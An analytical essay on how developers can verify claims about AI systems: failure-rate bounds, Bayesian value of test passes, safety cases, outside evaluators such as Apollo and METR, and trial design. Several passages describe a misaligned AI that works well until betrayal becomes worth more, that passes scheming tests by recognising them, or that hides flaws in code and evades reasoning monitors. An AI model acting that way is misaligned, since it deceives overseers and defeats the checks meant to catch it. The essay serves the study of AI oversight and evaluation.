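Even if someone has correctly measured how much difference the AI made to the output, people may be no better off. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, so it has not helped any patient. An AI that halves the time a betting company needs to build an app helps the company, but some of the app's users may lose their savings. Downloads are at best a proxy for benefit, and for this app more downloads could mean more harm.

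Years of good work do not show that a system aims at what people want. A clerk who plans to embezzle has good reason to keep perfect accounts until his employer lets him sign cheques. Similarly, an AI system whose choices tend towards some other end could do good work for as long as that serves the end, whether or not it has anything like a plan.

A calculation shows when the system would stop working well. Suppose each month of good work brings it one unit of whatever it pursues, perhaps by keeping it in operation, and each month counts 5% less than the one before. Working well forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If the system can only edit a website, and the best betrayal is therefore worth 8, it will keep working well. If the company then gives it control of payments and a betrayal becomes worth 50, it will betray the company. Until then, its record could be identical to the record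 of a system that pursues the company's interests. As with the tutoring program, two reward functions fit the same log, and more months of website editing would not distinguish them.

The record is still some evidence about an AI's aims. It is strong evidence that the system doesn't do damage whenever it can. It is also evidence that the system isn't waiting for a worthwhile opportunity to do damage, if it has already had one. A month in which a system could have moved money unnoticed and didn't is stronger evidence than a year of correcting typos. Even then, the system may have judged that someone was watching, or the damage may be hidden in its work. A merged change with a concealed flaw looks like any other contribution, and by the end of He and colleagues' study, nearly a third of the company's pull requests had no human reviewer.

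By itself, a contribution record can support a claim about ability, namely that the system can do work of this kind to a standard that its reviewers accept. For larger claims, a developer would have to log other things with it:

- Failures, abandoned attempts and damage. An agent that fixes a thousand bugs and deletes one customer's files has a thousand entries in its favour if the log lists only accepted work.
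- Costs. At the company in the study, spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026.
- Who checked each piece of work, who used it, and what happened to them afterwards.
- What would have happened otherwise. The developer could withhold the AI from a random selection of tasks, or give some to another model, and compare the results.
- What the system had permission to do at the time, what it could have gained by misusing that permission, and whether anyone would have noticed.

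## What a meaningful claim of verification must state

How much a developer needs to log depends on what it wants to show. The developer with a million thumbs-up claimed only that its assistant was good for people. No record could confirm or refute that, because the developer had not said which people, compared with what, or for how long. A checkable claim has eight parts, each of which addresses a dispute about the evidence.

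| Part of the claim | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| System version | After an update, the results describe a model that nobody uses any more |
| Population and setting | The system may act differently with other users or other tools, or outside a test |
| Outcome | People can agree on every fact about Ruth and still disagree about whether she is better off |
| Comparison | The same people might have done as well without the assistant |
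| Horizon | A benefit in the first week may be gone by the fourth |
| Tolerated failure rate | A better average can hide serious harm to a few |
| Confidence | Nobody can tell a reliable system from a lucky run |
| Result that would refute it | The developer can explain away any bad news |

A meaningful claim of verification must state the test setting, even when the test goes perfectly. According to Santos-Grueiro, a pass shows only that a system belongs to the class of systems that comply under that test.

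### How many clean trials a low failure rate needs

As with the million checked conversations, *n* independent random trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
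| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |

At two minutes per conversation, a reviewer would need 100,000 hours, or about fifty working years, to read three million conversations. In practice a developer would use another model as the grader, and graders miss some failures. If the grader catches only half of all failures, a clean record bounds only the rate of failures it would catch, and the true failure rate could be twice that bound.

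A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so 3,000 trials with one failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 630. A developer who fixes the fault cannot then report the remaining 2,999 trials as clean, because the fix creates a new version, which needs new trials.

The formula also assumes that the result of one trial gives no hint about the next. Suppose a tester writes 30 scenarios and has a model reword each one 100 times. If the assistant always treats every wording of a scenario alike, she has run 30 trials and not 3,000, and her bound is about 1 in 10. For weaker dependence, a rough guide is

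$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where *m* is the number of wordings per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, her 3,000 trials are worth about 275, and the bound is about 1 in 90.

A change in the population of conversations can weaken the claim as much. Suppose that 1% of 3,000 randomly chosen conversations concerned medication, and none of the 3,000 contained a failure. The failure rate on medication could still be 1 in 10, since that would add only 1 in 1,000 to the overall rate. If a hospital then adopts the assistant and 20% of conversations concern medication, the overall rate could be 1 in 50. This is twenty times the earlier bound, because medication is now twenty times as common. If the new users raise a subject that was not in the sample, there is no bound for that subject.

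### What a pass is worth

A low failure rate in testing says little about a system's aims if a misaligned system would have done equally well. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let *m* now be the probability, before the test, that the system is misaligned, and let *q* be the chance that a misaligned system passes. If aligned systems always pass, then after a pass

$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{m\,q}{m\,q+(1-m)}.$$

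| How often misaligned systems pass | Suspicion after a pass, if it was 10% | Suspicion after a pass, if it was 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 49% |

In the bottom row, the test hardly changes anyone's mind, however many questions it contains. Readers will disagree about *m*, but they can each use their own figure if the developer publishes an estimate of *q*. The developer can estimate *q* from models with planted faults, but that estimate, like the miss rate of a deception probe, may be too low for other models. For a model that recognises nearly every test for scheming, *q* could be close to 1.

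A second test helps only if it would catch systems that the first one missed. Two independent tests, each with a *q* of 5%, would reduce a 10% suspicion to about 0.03%. If the same misaligned systems pass both tests, the suspicion stays at 0.6%.

### Safety cases

A developer usually has several kinds of evidence, none sufficient alone, and has to show how they combine. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into narrower claims that would together make it true, and gives the evidence for each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presented safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough.

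The narrower claims let a critic attack one step at a time. OpenAI has asked Apollo Research to assess four of them about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developer:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

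The third claim depends on the fourth, because an absence of recorded attempts is weak evidence if the company would have missed any that occurred. Doubts about the monitoring of written reasoning therefore weaken both claims.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

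Under the proposal, a member of another team also writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and estimating the risk separately, 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company should be ready to pause every run it affects. This last rule is valuable because it obliges the company to act on evidence against its own safety case.

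According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not the later use of a model, so a safety case of this kind would not support a claim about users. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI blogger thezvi calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that meeting all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is the habit of enumerating risks. A list can be complete by its writers' standards and still omit the fault that matters, as OpenAI's release tests omitted sycophancy.

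OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. The reviewers it names are OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An outsider who has to take their word for the evidence can check whether a safety case's argument is valid, but not whether its premises are true.

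### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and unfinished models.

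| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses the staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It may not publish results about internal-only models |
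| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams. METR had said in October that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise, and so do three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. He adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious gap for a safety case, because a rule letting any senior leader veto a run offers no protection if the company starts runs without asking them.

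Apollo's terms for publishing are better than the criticism suggests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. To publish something it learned from an employee, Apollo needs either independent proof or formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers would at least know where the evidence has gaps.

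Evaluators also need time. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Like automated graders, these agents can miss failures, so the investigators' report needs an estimate of how often the agents do.

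### Who holds the data

A developer can publish a precise number that nobody else can check. For example, OpenAI has released a history of its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, to help establish a common measure of progress. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the figures come from the company's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

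Claims about users are also hard to verify because no single party has all the data. The developer has the conversations, but only the users know how their lives went afterwards. Privacy restrictions like those that confined Sharma and colleagues to single conversations make it harder to connect the two. There is good reason for such restrictions, since anyone from Ruth's choir could recognise her in five years of evening conversations, even with every name removed.

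Researchers can ask people for permission to link their conversations to later surveys, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Researchers can also keep the data separate, with a university holding the survey answers, the developer holding the transcripts, and a random code connecting them. Only totals would leave the system, so the developer would never see any individual's survey answers.

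Keeping the answers from the developer also protects the measure's value as evidence, which is lost once the developer trains on it. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of an assistant, all of them bad, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the developer releases that one and reports only its result, the 5% error rate greatly understates the chance that a bad assistant passes. The body that holds the measure should therefore limit how often the developer may try, and publish the result of every attempt.

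OpenAI's guidelines apply the same principle to written reasoning. The Indian Express reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's reasoning during training, so that models do not learn to evade the people and programs that monitor it.

### Profiles in place of single scores

Most published alignment scores omit several of the eight parts. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 benchmarks in May 2026. Two trained coders rated each benchmark from 0 to 2 on whether it measured eight aspects of an interaction, such as asking for missing information or remembering what a user had said.

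None of the 16 measured whether the system helps a user check its answer, for instance by citing evidence or admitting uncertainty. Only one partly assessed whether users can steer how the system reaches an answer. Real data did not guarantee better coverage. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million logged conversations but scores only one reply per task.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also argue that a model's score cannot describe the product built around it. They imagine two medical services that use the same model. One passes on the model's first answer, and the other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone could not show this difference in how the services behave.

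One experiment tested three models with four sets of standing instructions, collecting 180 transcripts. One set told the model to state its assumptions and uncertainty and to offer the user ways to check the answer. It raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00 on a 0-to-2 scale for helping users check answers. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every set of instructions. The experiment was small and used written prompts in place of real users, but the large difference in how these two models responded is enough to show that a developer has to test the combination of model and instructions it sells.

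They propose that developers replace the single score with a profile of six entries:

1. The level of the claim: the model, a single reply, a whole interaction, or a system in use.
2. How the developer trained and tested the model.
3. Which aspects of interaction somebody measured.
4. The prompts, memory and tools around the model during the test.
5. The users, the tasks and the human oversight.
6. The combinations of these that the evidence supports.

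"Not measured" is an acceptable entry in the profile. A developer could still leave most of the profile blank and advertise the product as aligned, but readers would see the mismatch. The paper treats evidence from a lower level as an upper limit for claims at a higher one. That rule seems wrong, because Claude's score rose almost fivefold with better instructions.

The profile covers the version, population and setting well. It has no entry for five other things that a claim about people's lives must state: the comparison, the time horizon, the tolerated failure rate, the level of confidence, and the result that would refute it.

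### One complete claim

Suppose the developer wants to claim that its assistant improves people's lives over a year. It could publish the following before collecting any data.

> We will offer version 4.2 of our assistant, with standard instructions and memory switched on, to adults in Britain who have asked for it. After a year, their average Flourish Index will be at least 0.1 points higher than that of similar people who had to wait. Their average in each of the index's five domains will be at most 0.1 points lower. The share of people whose index has fallen by two points or more will be at most two percentage points higher. We will claim success only if the 95% confidence interval for each of these differences lies entirely on the right side of its limit. If any interval lies entirely on the wrong side, the claim is false.

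To test it, a university recruits 16,800 people who want the assistant and gives it to a random half of them at once. The others wait a year and may use anything else in the meantime, including rival assistants, because that is what they would do if this one did not exist. Everyone answers the flourishing questions at the start and after a year. The university includes in its results everyone given the assistant, even those who gave it up in the first week, and shows the developer no answers until the end.

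The numbers are based on an assumed standard deviation of 2 points, a true gain of 0.2 points and a dropout rate of 25%. About 6,300 people would remain in each group, which gives the study an 80% chance of showing a gain above 0.1 points. The confidence interval would extend about 0.07 points on either side of the estimate.

| Estimated average gain | 95% confidence interval | Verdict on the first part of the claim |
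|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.27 | Verified |
| 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.17 | Undecided |
| 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.09 | Refuted |

Participants who drop out could change the verdict. If the gain is 0.2 among those who answer, but among those who drop out the assistant's users did 0.2 points worse than the people who had to wait, the true average gain is only 0.1. The university should therefore pay people to answer the final survey whether or not they still use the assistant. Participants also know which group they are in, and a flattering assistant might raise their opinion of their own lives. Asking one friend of each participant about the friendship would partly check for this.

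Critics could reasonably reject the limits. Two percentage points would be two million people among a hundred million users, and halving that tolerance would require about four times as many participants. Some losses would also go uncounted. If Ruth's happiness rose by two points and her relationships score fell by four, her index would fall by only 0.4, so she would not count as harmed. A critic who cares most about friendship can ask for a separate limit on large falls in that domain. The trial would provide little evidence about rare disasters. If none of the 6,300 users suffered a particular serious harm, the rate could still be 1 in 2,100.

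The developer also has to keep version 4.2 running for the participants throughout the year, though most of its customers will have moved to newer versions. To extend the result to a newer version, the developer would need either another trial or a safety case that the updates did not change whatever produced the gain.
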